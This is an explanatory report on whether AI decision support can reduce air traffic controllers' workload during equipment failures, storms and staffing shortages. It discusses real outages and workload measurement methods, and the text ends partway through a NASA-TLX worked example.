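# Reducing Controller Workload with AI Decision Support in Degraded Air Traffic Control Operations

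## Air traffic control, workload and degraded operations

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and traffic flowing in an orderly way. Licensed controllers do this from the ground, mostly by watching a radar display and talking to pilots over the radio. They depend on radars, aircraft transponders, radios, telephone lines, flight-plan computers and the networks that connect them. When equipment fails, a storm closes the usual routes, or a shift is short-staffed, controllers keep working with less equipment, airspace or staff than their procedures were designed for.

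Developers are now building artificial intelligence (AI) into decision support software, which gives controllers information or suggestions but leaves the decisions to them. They are doing this partly because AI could reduce controllers' workload at difficult moments. But the software relies on much the same data and networks as the control room's other systems, and controllers need time to read and check its suggestions.

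### Working a sector

Air navigation authorities divide the sky into sectors, blocks of airspace small enough for one controller or a small team to handle. In a typical en route sector, which handles aircraft cruising between airports, two controllers sit side by side. The radar controller talks to the pilots and is responsible for keeping their aircraft apart. The planning controller agrees with neighbouring sectors where and at what height each aircraft will enter and leave, and tries to spot problems before they reach the radar controller. In quiet hours one person often does both jobs.

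Controllers must keep aircraft apart by at least a set distance, called the separation minimum. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider, teaches its trainees to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or, if they are closer than that, at least 1,000 feet apart vertically. Airliners cruise at roughly 8 nautical miles a minute, so two meeting head-on would close a gap of 5 nautical miles in under 20 seconds. Controllers therefore have to act on conflicts, which are predicted cases of two aircraft coming closer than the minimum, well before anything looks wrong on the radar.

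NATS also asks trainees to do more than the minimum. They learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller never speaks to the pilots again. This habit is important when equipment fails, because it gives the controller some time to respond after losing radio contact.

BAW123, a made-up flight from Carvell and colleagues' diagrams, illustrates what the job involves. Suppose it enters the sector at 28,000 feet and has to leave at 36,000. Another flight, AEU666, is cruising across its path at 33,000.

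Some minutes before BAW123 enters the sector, its callsign, aircraft type, route and height appear on a flight strip, which is either a slip of paper or a line on a screen. The neighbouring sector offers the flight at 28,000 feet over a particular point. The planning controller checks that no other aircraft will be there at that height, accepts, and records the agreement. The controller also has to agree a height and a transfer point with the sector the flight will enter next.

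Then the pilot calls on the sector's frequency, and the radar controller matches the voice to a symbol on the radar. If the aircraft comes from another agency, the controller confirms its identity, perhaps by asking the pilot to press a transponder button that highlights the symbol, and checks that the displayed altitude matches the one the pilot reports. The controller answers the call and marks the strip.

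The controller must notice that a straight climb would take BAW123 through AEU666's height at about the moment their tracks cross. Carvell and colleagues' diagrams show two remedies: stop the climb 1,000 feet below AEU666, or turn AEU666 behind BAW123 so that the climb can continue. The better choice depends on how fast BAW123 climbs, the wind, and whether the turn would push AEU666 towards a third aircraft. To stop the climb, the controller tells the pilot to climb to 32,000 feet, listens to the pilot repeat the instruction, corrects any mistake, writes down the new height, and then watches to confirm that the aircraft levels off.

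Once the two aircraft have passed, the controller must remember to clear BAW123 up to 36,000 feet. If it will not reach that level before the sector boundary, someone must call the next sector and renegotiate. Finally, the controller gives the pilot the next sector's frequency, hears it read back, and records the transfer.

This sequence is not difficult to manage for one aircraft, but it is harder in a busy sector, which may hold a dozen or more. Each aircraft is at a different point in the sequence, and all of them share a frequency on which only one person can usefully speak at a time.

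### Taskload, workload and situation awareness

Taskload is the work the situation demands: the number of aircraft, radio calls, conflicts and handovers. Workload is the share of a controller's mental capacity needed to meet that taskload. Workload often does not rise in step with taskload. Twelve aircraft on parallel tracks may be easy to handle, while six that must climb through each other's altitudes are not, and the same six feel harder at the end of a night shift than at the start of a shift. Researchers can count taskload from traffic records, but they have to measure workload through the controller's questionnaire answers, performance or bodily signals.

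Situation awareness is the controller's current understanding of the traffic and of what it will do next. In the example, it includes knowing that BAW123 is at 32,000 feet because of AEU666 and will be free to climb in three minutes. An overloaded controller stops updating this understanding, and rebuilding it once it is lost adds heavily to the workload.

Very high workload impairs controllers in fairly predictable ways. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a report by an American expert panel on automation, listed four weaknesses of skilled controllers. Two of them concern capacity: holding information in working memory while solving a problem, and projecting several flight paths forward in space and time. Both get harder with every added aircraft. Controllers under pressure typically protect separation first, giving up efficient routing and then the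 planning that lets them anticipate the next conflict.

The other two weaknesses the panel identified are failing to notice rare, unexpected events and seeing what one expects instead of what is there. Both can cause errors when there is too little to do. Attention drifts in a quiet sector, and a wrong height or a missed turn can go unnoticed for some time. The Maastricht centre handles high-altitude traffic over part of north-west Europe. *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, a set of slides by Hendrickx, describes controllers' work there as boring during the pandemic, when traffic collapsed, and mentions high-intensity training to keep them competent.

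A tool that lowers workload helps an overloaded controller, but it may make a controller who already has little to do slower to react when something happens.

### Degraded operations

Degraded operations are air traffic control carried out when equipment, data, the environment or staffing is worse than normal procedures assume. The definition is deliberately broad and includes both a failed radio and a thunderstorm, because each leaves the controller with the same aircraft and fewer ways to manage them.

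A recent example of lost equipment occurred on Friday 13 November 2026, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, stopped departures nationwide for about five hours. An update to the network that connects the control system had led to a reboot, a crash and an outage, according to sources quoted in CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). The FAA's own statement, reproduced in Altman and Rogoway's *FAA Orders Ground Stop For All Flights Across The U.S* (2026), referred to communication issues at several en route control centres. It was the first nationwide stop since January 2023, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights, as reported in PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026). A ground stop cuts taskload by holding all departing aircraft on the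 ground, but controllers must still bring down the aircraft already in the air with whatever equipment is left.

Incorrect data can be more dangerous than missing data because the display looks normal. Suppose BAW123's transponder reports 32,000 feet when the aircraft is at 33,000. The radar display shows it safely below AEU666 when it is not, and any software using the same altitude will also miss the conflict. Controllers therefore compare the displayed altitude with the pilot's report.

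Severe weather limits the routes and turns a controller can use, even when all the equipment is working. A line of thunderstorms across the sector closes several routes at once. Pilots ask to deviate, often at the same time, and a turn that would have resolved a conflict an hour earlier now leads into a storm cell.

When staffing is short, fewer controllers handle the same traffic, or the same controllers work longer hours. A National Academies report found that staffing problems are adding to American controllers' overtime and fatigue, according to a summary that accompanies the Flight Safety Foundation's *Human-AI Collaboration in Air Traffic Control*. Fatigue raises workload even when taskload stays the same.

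The National Research Council panel also wrote that controllers solve problems very well when they have accurate information that stays in view, and that they can clearly outperform automation when a problem calls for creativity. This helps explain why degraded operations are difficult for them. A failed display or a false altitude reading takes that information away, so the controller has to hold the traffic picture in memory, which is one of the weaknesses the panel lists.

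### Where software can help

The panel described automation on separate scales for acquiring information, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the first scale in two, which gives the four stages that researchers now commonly use.

| Stage | In the BAW123 example | Software today |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Finding the aircraft, its height and its planned route | Radar tracking, electronic flight data, filters that hide irrelevant traffic |
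| Analysing it | Seeing that the climb will meet AEU666 | Flight-path prediction and conflict detection |
| Choosing an action | Stopping the climb at 32,000 feet | Speed advisories for arrivals in the United States; conflict solutions in prototypes |
| Carrying it out | Giving the instruction, handing the flight over | Text messages to the cockpit by data link, electronic handover |

The panel used a ten-level scale for automation in the third stage. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one action, at level 5 it carries out that action if the human approves, at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the action, and at level 10 the computer acts alone and ignores the human. The panel advised keeping automation at the lower levels when the outcome is uncertain. A computer may safely hand a flight over to the next controller because little can go wrong. Issuing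 an instruction to a pilot is riskier because the pilot may be unable to comply or may get it wrong.

Failures and storms make outcomes less certain, so under the panel's rule, software should decide less during degraded operations, even though that is when controllers most want their workload reduced.

Carvell and colleagues, writing in January 2026, say that tools in service identify possible conflicts and predict flight paths "without offering suggestions of what actions to take". This seems right for conflicts, since the *ARGOS Factsheet* from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation that runs the Maastricht centre, also describes current aids as limited to detecting them. ARGOS is the centre's planned next system. It would show the controller the conflict-free solutions, propose the best ones, and carry them out by itself under certain conditions, such as night traffic.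 Hendrickx's slides describe support for the controller in complex situations and full automation of separation in basic ones. According to the slides, ARGOS must keep aircraft 5 nautical miles apart now, but to allow for uncertainty it must keep them 6 apart in its prediction one minute ahead and 8 apart eight minutes ahead. Carvell and colleagues note that ARGOS was still a prototype and not in operation.

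Their claim is too broad, though, if applied to suggestions in general. The FAA's Time-Based Flow Management software sequences and schedules aircraft converging on a busy airport. In the 2010s, the FAA added a function that gives en route controllers speed advisories to help individual aircraft meet their slots. These advisories are suggestions, but they serve the schedule, and the controller still has to work out whether a slowed aircraft will conflict with other traffic.

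The FAA's newest tool also makes recommendations, but they go to FAA specialists rather than directly to controllers. SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) combines about 200 streams of data on weather, traffic, staffing and other factors to predict congestion. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the FAA was extending it to all 22 en route centres in November 2026. The specialists study the output and pass scheduling recommendations to a national command centre, which forwards them to each facility. Local managers then decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated.

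The FAA's *SMART One Pager* says the system will identify "potential conflicts". These are clashes of schedule and route, shown in a shared view before flights depart, rather than pairs of aircraft about to come within 5 miles of each other. AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* quotes Nick Daniels, president of the controllers' union, making the same distinction: "Humans will separate airplanes." SMART could still reduce a radar controller's workload by sending fewer aircraft into a crowded sector, but it would not help the controller separate BAW123 and AEU666.

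### The balance of mental work

AI support reduces controllers' workload in the worst conditions only if it removes more mental work than it adds. Software can take over searching, calculating, remembering and typing, but controllers then have to read each suggestion, judge whether to believe it, correct it if necessary, and monitor a tool that may itself be running on bad data.

AI assistants do not necessarily reduce workload. *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed assistants for both pilots and controllers, and the cockpit results are mixed. With an assistant called HARVIS, seven professional pilots in a simulator made better and more timely decisions to abandon a landing, but their overall mental workload did not fall significantly. Pilots who tried another version, built to suggest new routes in bad weather or after a system failure, said that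 it sometimes added to their workload by displaying too much data. A third tool tracked pilots' eyes and gave a spoken reminder when they neglected an instrument. It slightly raised workload in easy scenarios, but in demanding ones it tended to improve situation awareness and the accuracy of the heading flown. Only five pilots took part in that trial, and flying an approach is a different task from controlling traffic in a sector. Still, the results give some reason to think that the same tool can be a nuisance in calm conditions and useful in hard ones, or the reverse.

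An organisation may use the capacity that decision support frees to handle more traffic. Hendrickx's slides list "less stress but more traffic" among the reasons for building ARGOS. If managers add aircraft and the support then fails, the controller has to handle more traffic by hand than anyone would have allowed into the sector without that support.

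## How failures and disruptions add to workload

A failure gives controllers extra tasks and takes away some of the tools they use for their usual ones. When the telephone line to the next sector goes dead, the planning controller must find another way to reach the controller there, while still having to agree on an altitude for every aircraft about to enter that sector. How much workload this adds depends on the traffic, the controller, and what else is going wrong at the time.

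### Twelve retired controllers

In *Designing Graceful Degradation into Complex Systems* (2018), Edwards and Lee, who worked at a NASA centre in California, asked 12 retired controllers about such situations. Nine had worked at the Oakland en route centre, one at the Los Angeles centre and two at the facility that handles approaches to the San Francisco Bay airports. The 12 controllers had an average of 27 years' experience, and all had trained other controllers on the job.

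Each controller took part in two exercises of about an hour. In the first, an interview, they described storms, emergencies and equipment failures from their careers, how they responded, and how fatigue or teamwork affected them. In the second, they looked at a map of a sector holding 20 aircraft, a moderate to high load, and imagined working it in four situations: on a normal day, with a failure of data link (which sends text messages to cockpits), with a thunderstorm reaching 40,000 feet moving across the sector and blocking several traffic flows, and with both the storm and the data link failure. The sector and traffic stayed the same so that the researchers could compare what each controller expected in each situation.

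The controllers in this study, all male volunteers from California, were recalling or predicting events. They did not control traffic during the study, and nobody measured their workload. Their answers about data link need particular caution because the FAA had not yet put it into routine use at en route centres over land. The study is good evidence of what goes wrong and how experienced controllers respond, but it cannot show how much workload any one failure adds.

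The causes the controllers named fell into three groups: technology, the environment and people.

Technology problems included the complete loss of radar, radio or telephone lines, and partial losses, such as a display that shows an aircraft's position but not its callsign. The controllers also complained about tools that worked as designed. Near airports, where many aircraft climb and descend, the conflict alert went off so often that some controllers stopped paying attention to it, which made it easier to miss a real warning.

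Among the factors in the environment group, the controllers most often mentioned weather, aircraft emergencies and pilots' requests. During a storm, they often let pilots choose their own way around it, then had to watch how far each one strayed before returning to the route. In turbulence, pilots all wanted the same smooth altitude. The same storm could also add little work. One controller described an "easy thunderstorm" as one where a pilot asks to turn right and no other aircraft is in the way.

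The third group covered the controllers themselves: fatigue, stress, misheard instructions, an outdated mental picture, or a partner who waits to be told what to do. Staffing affects several of these. EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) cites figures from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, showing that the United States had 13,164 controllers at the end of the 2025 fiscal year, about 6% fewer than in 2015. Flights using the system rose by about 10% between 2015 and 2024.

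Edwards and Lee also separated direct effects from indirect ones. A radar failure acts directly because controllers can no longer see the traffic, and the service slows or stops. A thunderstorm often acts indirectly. It forces aircraft to make more turns, which raises workload, and an overloaded or tired controller then misses something. Indirect effects usually leave more time to respond but are harder to notice, and Edwards and Lee argue that designers and risk assessors are more likely to overlook them.

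### Surprise, speed and duration

The controllers distinguished sharply between predictable and unexpected problems. With a good forecast, supervisors might start planning for weather 24 hours ahead, and controllers could rehearse their solutions before the first pilot asked to deviate. Edwards and Lee defined four types of situation, based on whether the problem was expected and how quickly it developed.

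| | Builds up gradually | Happens suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | A storm that arrives as forecast. Managers have limited the traffic and controllers have a plan. | A forecast storm that arrives early. The plan exists, but controllers have to use it at once. |
| **Unexpected** | An unpredicted build-up of traffic. There is no plan, but there is some time to make one. | A radar failure or an aircraft emergency. There is no plan and very little time. |

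The bottom right-hand case adds the most immediate workload. The controller's plan for the next ten minutes is suddenly useless, and the controller has to make a new one while the aircraft keep moving. This requires an accurate picture of the traffic, which the controller may have lost at the same time.

The length of a failure also affects workload. Controllers can handle a short failure with their spare capacity, sometimes with no visible effect on traffic. A long failure tires them, so the same number of aircraft becomes harder to handle in the third hour than in the first. Apparently good performance early in an outage is therefore weak evidence that controllers can sustain it.

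### How problems compound

The controllers considered a single problem part of the job and worried more about several at once. Problems sometimes coincide by chance, as when a passenger falls ill during a storm, and sometimes one causes another, as when a long outage tires the controller. One controller recalled handling 17 or 18 aircraft in poor weather on a night when technicians took the radar's processing out of service. He had only raw radar returns and was trying to keep the aircraft an extra three miles apart. He said that if he had looked away at all, he would have lost his mental picture of the traffic.

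Edwards and Lee report that controllers saw such effects as compounding rather than adding up, and one of them used the word "exponential". This is an impression that nobody has tested by fitting a curve. A controller with spare capacity can absorb one problem with little outward sign, but a second may then demand more capacity than remains. Crossing that limit would feel to the controller much like exponential growth, even if each problem added the same amount of work.

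Failures and disruptions are also likely to compound, because one problem often rules out the solution to another. A controller who no longer trusts the displayed altitudes would want to keep aircraft further apart horizontally, but a storm may leave too little room to do so.

The controllers thought an accumulation of small problems was more common than a spectacular failure. They also said that a well-rested controller, or a partner who noticed a missed turn, could stop a busy spell from becoming dangerous. They rarely mentioned equipment failures that caused other equipment failures, and Edwards and Lee attributed this to backups. The two American outages described below are exceptions, and in each, radar and radio depended on the same telecommunications network.

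### When a working tool is no use

Edwards and Lee use the term "functional failure" for a tool that works but cannot do its job in the current situation. Their main example is data link in a thunderstorm. On a calm day, a controller can draw a new route on the screen, send it to the cockpit as text and move on to other work. In a storm, pilots need quick answers and may reject a route because of what they see ahead. The controllers expected to go back to voice communication in those conditions, even though the data link would still be working normally and no warning light would come on.

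When a tool has a functional failure during a storm, the controller has to handle the extra work the storm creates and also take back the work the tool had been doing. One controller imagined having to start speaking every instruction at peak traffic and said it "would push me over the edge".

Staff might not start the contingency plan for broken equipment, because the equipment has not broken. Managers might also keep sending the amount of traffic they set when they assumed the tool would help. *Towards Designing Graceful Degradation into Trajectory Based Operations* (2017), an earlier literature review by the same researchers, Edwards and Lee, raised the same worry about outright failure. It contrasts graceful degradation, in which a system loses function in stages, with a "brittle" system, which loses function suddenly.

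This is a serious problem for AI decision support, since designers want it to be useful during storms and emergencies. A tool that suggests turns to resolve conflicts but does not account for which gaps between storm cells pilots will accept could produce one unusable suggestion after another, even with no fault in its code. Edwards and Lee recommend that designers make tools work in the conditions that add most to controllers' workload, or state clearly when the tools will not work so that centres can plan for it.

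### The first minutes after losing radar or radio

The steps below follow the interviewed controllers' descriptions, with an added example in which BAW123 is climbing through a sector that AEU666 is crossing at 33,000 feet. The steps overlap in practice, and each centre has its own procedures.

Noticing a failure adds monitoring and diagnosis to the controller's workload while they are still working the traffic. A display that freezes, or drops one aircraft in five, is much harder to notice than a screen that goes black, because everything on it still looks plausible. Radio trouble is also ambiguous. If BAW123 does not answer, the pilot may have missed the call, or either the aircraft's radio or the centre's transmitter may have failed, so the controller calls another aircraft to find out.

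The interviewed controllers said their first priority was to make sure that all aircraft were separated. If the radar has failed but the radio works, the controller relies on flight strips, memory and pilots' position reports. Controllers prefer to separate aircraft by altitude, because two aircraft holding different altitudes need little watching. If that is impossible, international rules typically require 10 or 15 minutes between aircraft following each other at the same altitude without radar. At 8 nautical miles a minute, 10 minutes is 80 nautical miles, whereas radar separation is 5 nautical miles. The controller has to remember positions and project them forward, two tasks that the National Research Council panel listed as weak points even in skilled controllers.

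If the radio fails but the radar still works, the controller can see a conflict developing but cannot warn the pilots on the normal frequency. *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026) cites the FAA as saying that a switch to backup radio seldom takes more than 60 seconds in a typical outage. A cruising airliner covers about 8 nautical miles in 60 seconds, more than the separation minimum. The outcome depends largely on the instructions the controller gave before the failure. If BAW123 has been told to stop its climb at 32,000 feet, it will level off safely below AEU666. If the controller let it climb, meaning to turn AEU666 a moment later, the two aircraft are now converging. The controller can try the emergency frequency, or ask a pilot who can still hear to relay a message.

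When communications failed, the interviewed controllers looked for a neighbouring sector or centre that could talk to the aircraft for them. Someone has to tell that neighbour which aircraft are coming, at what heights, and what instructions they have already received. This means more talking and listening, and keeping track of what each person now knows. In a two-person team, the planning controller can do much of this, but a controller working alone has to stop watching the traffic to make the call.

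When radar fails, the controller has to find out where each aircraft is. If each position report takes 15 seconds, 12 aircraft need three minutes, which leaves little time on the frequency for anything else, and the earliest reports are out of date by the end. When the radar returns, the controller must match each symbol to a flight again and look for aircraft that turned or levelled off unexpectedly. Controllers do this by comparing the display with what they remember, so they can easily miss a change they don't expect.

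The controllers' second imperative was to get aircraft out of the sector as quickly as possible. Supervisors and neighbouring sectors also have to stop new ones arriving. Restricting entry eventually eases the controller's workload, but it first demands more attention, because the controller has to plan and negotiate which flights can still come in, which must hold, and which can go around the sector.

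Research on recovery from failures and emergencies supports the idea that the same fault can produce very different amounts of work. Branka Subotic and colleagues at Imperial College London described the context of a controller's recovery from equipment failure using 20 factors, including ones related to the failure, the controller and the traffic. In 2014 they published a method for combining these factors into a single score, which they had tested in simulations at one control centre. Stathis Malakis, Tom Kontogiannis and Barry Kirwan studied how controllers manage emergencies and unusual situations in two papers published in 2010. They examined individual strategies, such as recognising the problem, coping with uncertainty and planning ahead, and how teams exchange information and divide tasks.

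Edwards and Lee's controllers said that nearly all of their techniques were meant to gain time or space. They widened the gaps between aircraft, used simpler routes and, as a last resort, borrowed airspace from a neighbour. They had learned most of this on the job, so newer controllers may have fewer techniques to draw on. Somebody also has to notice that the techniques are needed. A controller who is too absorbed to realise that they are starting to lose their mental picture of the traffic has to rely on a colleague to notice.

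### The nationwide ground stop of 13 November 2026

Three days after this outage, EconoTimes reported that investigators were still considering user error, an installation error or a faulty router as the cause. FAA head Bryan Bedford gave Congress a fuller explanation on 1 December, reported in MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Technicians had tried and failed to install a router at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. They returned on 13 November and installed it even though an undiscovered flaw in the fibre-optic line was giving it trouble joining the network. The installation set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, and the flood spread across the network to the en route centres.

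*New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that L3Harris, the FAA's network contractor, found that two types of router were incompatible and that switching a circuit from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. This is consistent with Bedford's account of the mechanism, but Bedford emphasizes the decision to force the installation through more than L3Harris does.

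Problems began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and reached 17 of the 22 en route centres. Some airport approach facilities were also affected, according to EconoTimes. The network was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Controllers reported that radar and radio signals were intermittent and that the fault affected both their primary and backup lines. *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights* (Bohrer and D'Innocenzio, 2026) quotes a former FAA airspace manager who called it a rolling outage, which can hit different centres unpredictably.

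An intermittent fault may be harder for a controller to manage than a complete failure. When radar fails completely, everyone knows it and can switch to another way of working. If the picture returns after 20 seconds, the controller has to decide whether to trust it, and may have to decide again a minute later. If the backup is flickering too, the controller has no reliable system to switch to. The outage was also sudden, unexpected and long, the three features that the retired controllers said make a failure worse.

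The ground stop ended at 8:15 p.m., after L3Harris had blocked network traffic from the Arkansas site and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. It was the longest nationwide stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scribner cites reports that about 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began and that all of them landed safely. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said they landed using "well-known procedures". The public accounts cover the routers in much more detail than the controllers, and they give little evidence of how close to their limits controllers in those 17 centres were working.

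### Newark, 2025

A much shorter failure had longer-lasting effects at Newark, one of the three main airports serving New York. In July 2024 the FAA moved the controllers who handle Newark's approaches from Long Island to Philadelphia. Their radar data still came over telecommunications lines from equipment in New York. On 28 April 2025 those lines failed, and for about 90 seconds the controllers could not see aircraft on their displays or talk to the pilots. The displays went dark again for about 90 seconds early on 9 May.

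An aircraft approaching an airport at 250 knots flies about 6 nautical miles in 90 seconds, roughly twice the distance controllers normally keep between aircraft there. Hardly any of the steps described above are possible when both radar and radio fail. The controllers could not ask pilots for their positions or assign new altitudes. They had to rely on instructions already given, pilots following lost-communication procedures, and onboard collision-avoidance equipment.

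The FAA said afterwards that some controllers had taken time off to recover from the stress of the outages, and that it could not quickly replace people with such specialised training. The equipment problem had made the staffing problem worse, the kind of link between causes that Edwards and Lee describe. The agency added new telecommunications connections and a temporary backup. It also capped the airport at 28 arrivals and 28 departures an hour while a runway was under reconstruction, and then at 34 of each. The caps were due to the runway work, short staffing and unreliable equipment, so the two 90-second failures were not the only cause of the lost flights.

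### Interference with satellite navigation

Some degradation has no clear beginning, such as interference with satellite navigation. Ground transmitters, particularly around conflict zones, drown out the satellites' weak signals (jamming) or imitate them so that an aircraft's receiver calculates a false position (spoofing). The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted 220% more losses of satellite signal in 2024 than in 2021.

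Some aircraft in a sector lose their position while others, with different equipment, are unaffected. A pilot who has lost position may drift off the planned route and ask for headings, and the controller then has to do some of that pilot's navigating as well as keep the traffic apart. Ordinary radar still shows where the aircraft is, because it measures the position from the ground. Many modern surveillance systems instead rely on the position that the aircraft broadcasts, which may be missing or wrong. The controller has to remember which aircraft are affected and how far to trust the position each one reports.

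Each aircraft affected by satellite navigation interference needs only a few more calls and slightly closer monitoring, and controllers in the affected regions can prepare because they expect it. But the interference may last for months, so stopping traffic until it ends is impractical. Finnair did suspend its flights to Tartu, Estonia, for about a month in spring 2024, after interference forced two of them to turn back. The approaches in use there depended on satellite navigation, and the airport needed time to set up an alternative.

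### Restricting traffic

The standard remedy for a sector that can no longer cope is to send it fewer aircraft. One definition of graceful degradation in Edwards and Lee's 2017 review includes this step, requiring a system to stay safe until demand has fallen to a level it can still handle.

Managers can limit traffic by asking for larger gaps between aircraft entering a sector, sending flights around it, or accepting fewer arrivals each hour. If an airport faces too much traffic for a long period, the FAA can run a ground delay programme, which holds flights at their departure airports until an assigned time. A ground stop is more drastic. Under the FAA's *Section 13. Ground Stop(s)*, it overrides every other traffic measure, and managers must first consider less restrictive ones. They can use it when a facility cannot provide its normal service, when severe weather leaves no usable routes,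 or when a sector is close to saturation. A facility can stop traffic within its own area for problems that it expects to last up to 30 minutes. Wider stops go through the national command centre.

Restricting traffic has the advantage of lowering taskload without requiring controllers to trust anything new. It does not depend on software interpreting damaged data, and it gives controllers no suggestions to check. It also restores the time and space that the retired controllers said they needed.

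Restricting traffic disrupts airline operations, though. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations on 13 November, including 9,082 by major airlines, but noted that some had other causes. *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (Richardson, 2026) gives nearly 20,000, which probably includes later days. Airlines then had to move crews and aircraft back into position. Smaller restrictions also disrupt flights. An airline pilot writing for AOPA, an American pilots' association, described landing in Indianapolis after a radar and radio failure elsewhere. The FAA had slowed arrivals and imposed a partial ground stop, and several dozen diverted flights had to wait on the ground.

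Traffic restrictions also take time to reduce workload. A ground stop doesn't affect a flight that took off an hour ago and will reach the sector in ten minutes. Holding or diverting airborne aircraft creates more radio calls, some of them for controllers in sectors that had no problem of their own. When the stop ends, managers have to release the waiting flights gradually to avoid a new overload.

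AI support therefore has to improve on traffic restriction, the remedy that centres already have. The fairer test compares workload, separation and delay in a sector under restriction, with and without the tool. Outperforming an unaided controller who faces full traffic during a failure is not enough, since managers would not knowingly leave anyone in that position for long. A tool could help in the minutes before the restriction takes effect, while the aircraft already in the air still need attention. It might also let managers impose a milder restriction, particularly during storms or navigation interference, when much of the equipment still works.

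That second benefit brings back the risk of functional failure. If a centre accepts ten aircraft into a degraded sector instead of seven because of the tool, the controller needs either the tool to stay useful until traffic thins out or a workable plan for handling the extra three by hand.

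## How controller workload is measured

Managers need workload estimates to decide how many aircraft a degraded sector can take, and researchers need them to test whether a tool helps. They can estimate workload by adding up the tasks the traffic creates, asking the controller, watching what the controller does, or recording signals from the controller's body.

### Adding up the tasks

A taskload model estimates how much of an hour the controller will spend on tasks that an observer can list and time. The analyst multiplies the number of times each task occurs by its duration, adds up the results and divides by the time available:

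taskload = (count₁ × duration₁ + count₂ × duration₂ + …) ÷ time available

Modellers usually call the result "workload". Strictly it is taskload, because it comes out the same for a rested controller and an exhausted one.

Russo's *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology* describes the model EUROCONTROL uses to estimate how many flights a sector can handle. The model simulates flights through the sector. Each event, such as a first radio call or a descent, triggers tasks of fixed length: updating flight data, searching for conflicts, coordinating with neighbours, routine radio calls and radar work. At least two controllers from the centre concerned help set the task times and check that the simulated traffic behaves realistically.

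In this model, a sector reaches its theoretical capacity when the listed tasks fill 70% of the controller's time, or 42 minutes in an hour. The other 18 minutes cover activity with no clear beginning or end, such as general monitoring of the radar screen and recovering between busy spells. EUROCONTROL set the 70% threshold during the first CAPAN studies by adjusting the model alongside several real-time simulations. The threshold is therefore specific to this model and its list of tasks, and is not a measured limit of human mental capacity.

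Other authorities use different thresholds. In *Airspace Capacity* (2025), a record of questions and answers from an ICAO workshop, one participant said that Brazil and Saudi Arabia use 60% and the FAA 90%. The FAA's speaker, Vern Payne, said its figure is higher because American automation does much of the coordination and flight-data work, so controllers can spend more of the hour separating aircraft. By that reasoning, a centre that loses its automation should lower its threshold as well as allow more time for each task. Payne also wrote that equipment faults should reduce a sector's capacity for as long as they last, by an amount that managers work out with controllers and technicians.

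In an illustrative example, 30 aircraft enter a sector in an hour. Each needs 50 seconds of routine work, and the controller also has to resolve eight conflicts at 60 seconds each. A failure then adds 32 seconds of work per aircraft, perhaps because the controller has to ask for position reports and write down what the computer used to record.

| | Normal hour | Hour with the failure |
|---|---|---|
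| Routine work, 30 aircraft | 30 × 50 = 1,500 s | 30 × 82 = 2,460 s |
| Eight conflicts | 8 × 60 = 480 s | 8 × 60 = 480 s |
| Total | 1,980 s | 2,940 s |
| Share of 3,600 s | 55% | 82% |

On EUROCONTROL's scale, 55% is near the bottom of the "heavy load" band, which runs from 54% to 69%, and 82% is well inside "overload". To get back under 70% by restricting traffic, the centre would have to cut the flow from 30 aircraft an hour to 24, or to slightly above 24 if the lighter traffic also produced fewer conflicts. For workload to fall below 70% with all 30 aircraft, the software would have to save the controller 14 seconds per aircraft, after subtracting the time spent reading and checking its output.

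The task times in the example are realistic for a normal hour. Flynn, Benkouar and Christien (2003), in *Pessimistic Sector Capacity Estimation*, reduced EUROCONTROL's long task list to a few averages: 43 seconds of routine work per flight, 70 seconds for a crossing conflict, 10 seconds for a conflict between aircraft on the same or opposite tracks, and 15 seconds for monitoring a climb or descent. Thirty flights with eight crossing conflicts and ten level changes would take 2,000 seconds, or 56% of the hour.

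The 32 seconds is a guess, though, and any analyst who models a failure has to make a similar one, because task times usually come from normal work. Payne said an early FAA model's figure of 36 seconds per aircraft came from observers who sat behind controllers with stopwatches. Stopwatch timing also leaves out thinking, which is much of what a controller does after losing the radar picture.

Counting aircraft without considering the tasks they create is a poor way to measure controller workload. In one Maastricht sector, Flynn and colleagues found that anywhere from 29 to 51 flights an hour could produce a modelled load of 50% to 55%, depending on how the flights interacted.

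### Ratings after the task

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland drew on 16 experiments, ranging from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation, to find out what makes work feel demanding. Its six scales are mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. After a task, the participant marks each scale from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a higher mark means more load on every scale.

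The participant also weights the scales. NASA's manual describes a program that shows all 15 possible pairs of scales, and the participant picks whichever of each pair contributed more to the workload of that task. The number of times a scale wins, from 0 to 5, is its weight. The overall score is then:

NASA-TLX = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

A controller who has just finished a simulated radar failure might answer as follows. The numbers are made up.

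| Scale | Rating | Weight | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Temporal demand | 90 | 4 | 360 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Frustration | 60 | 1 | 60 |
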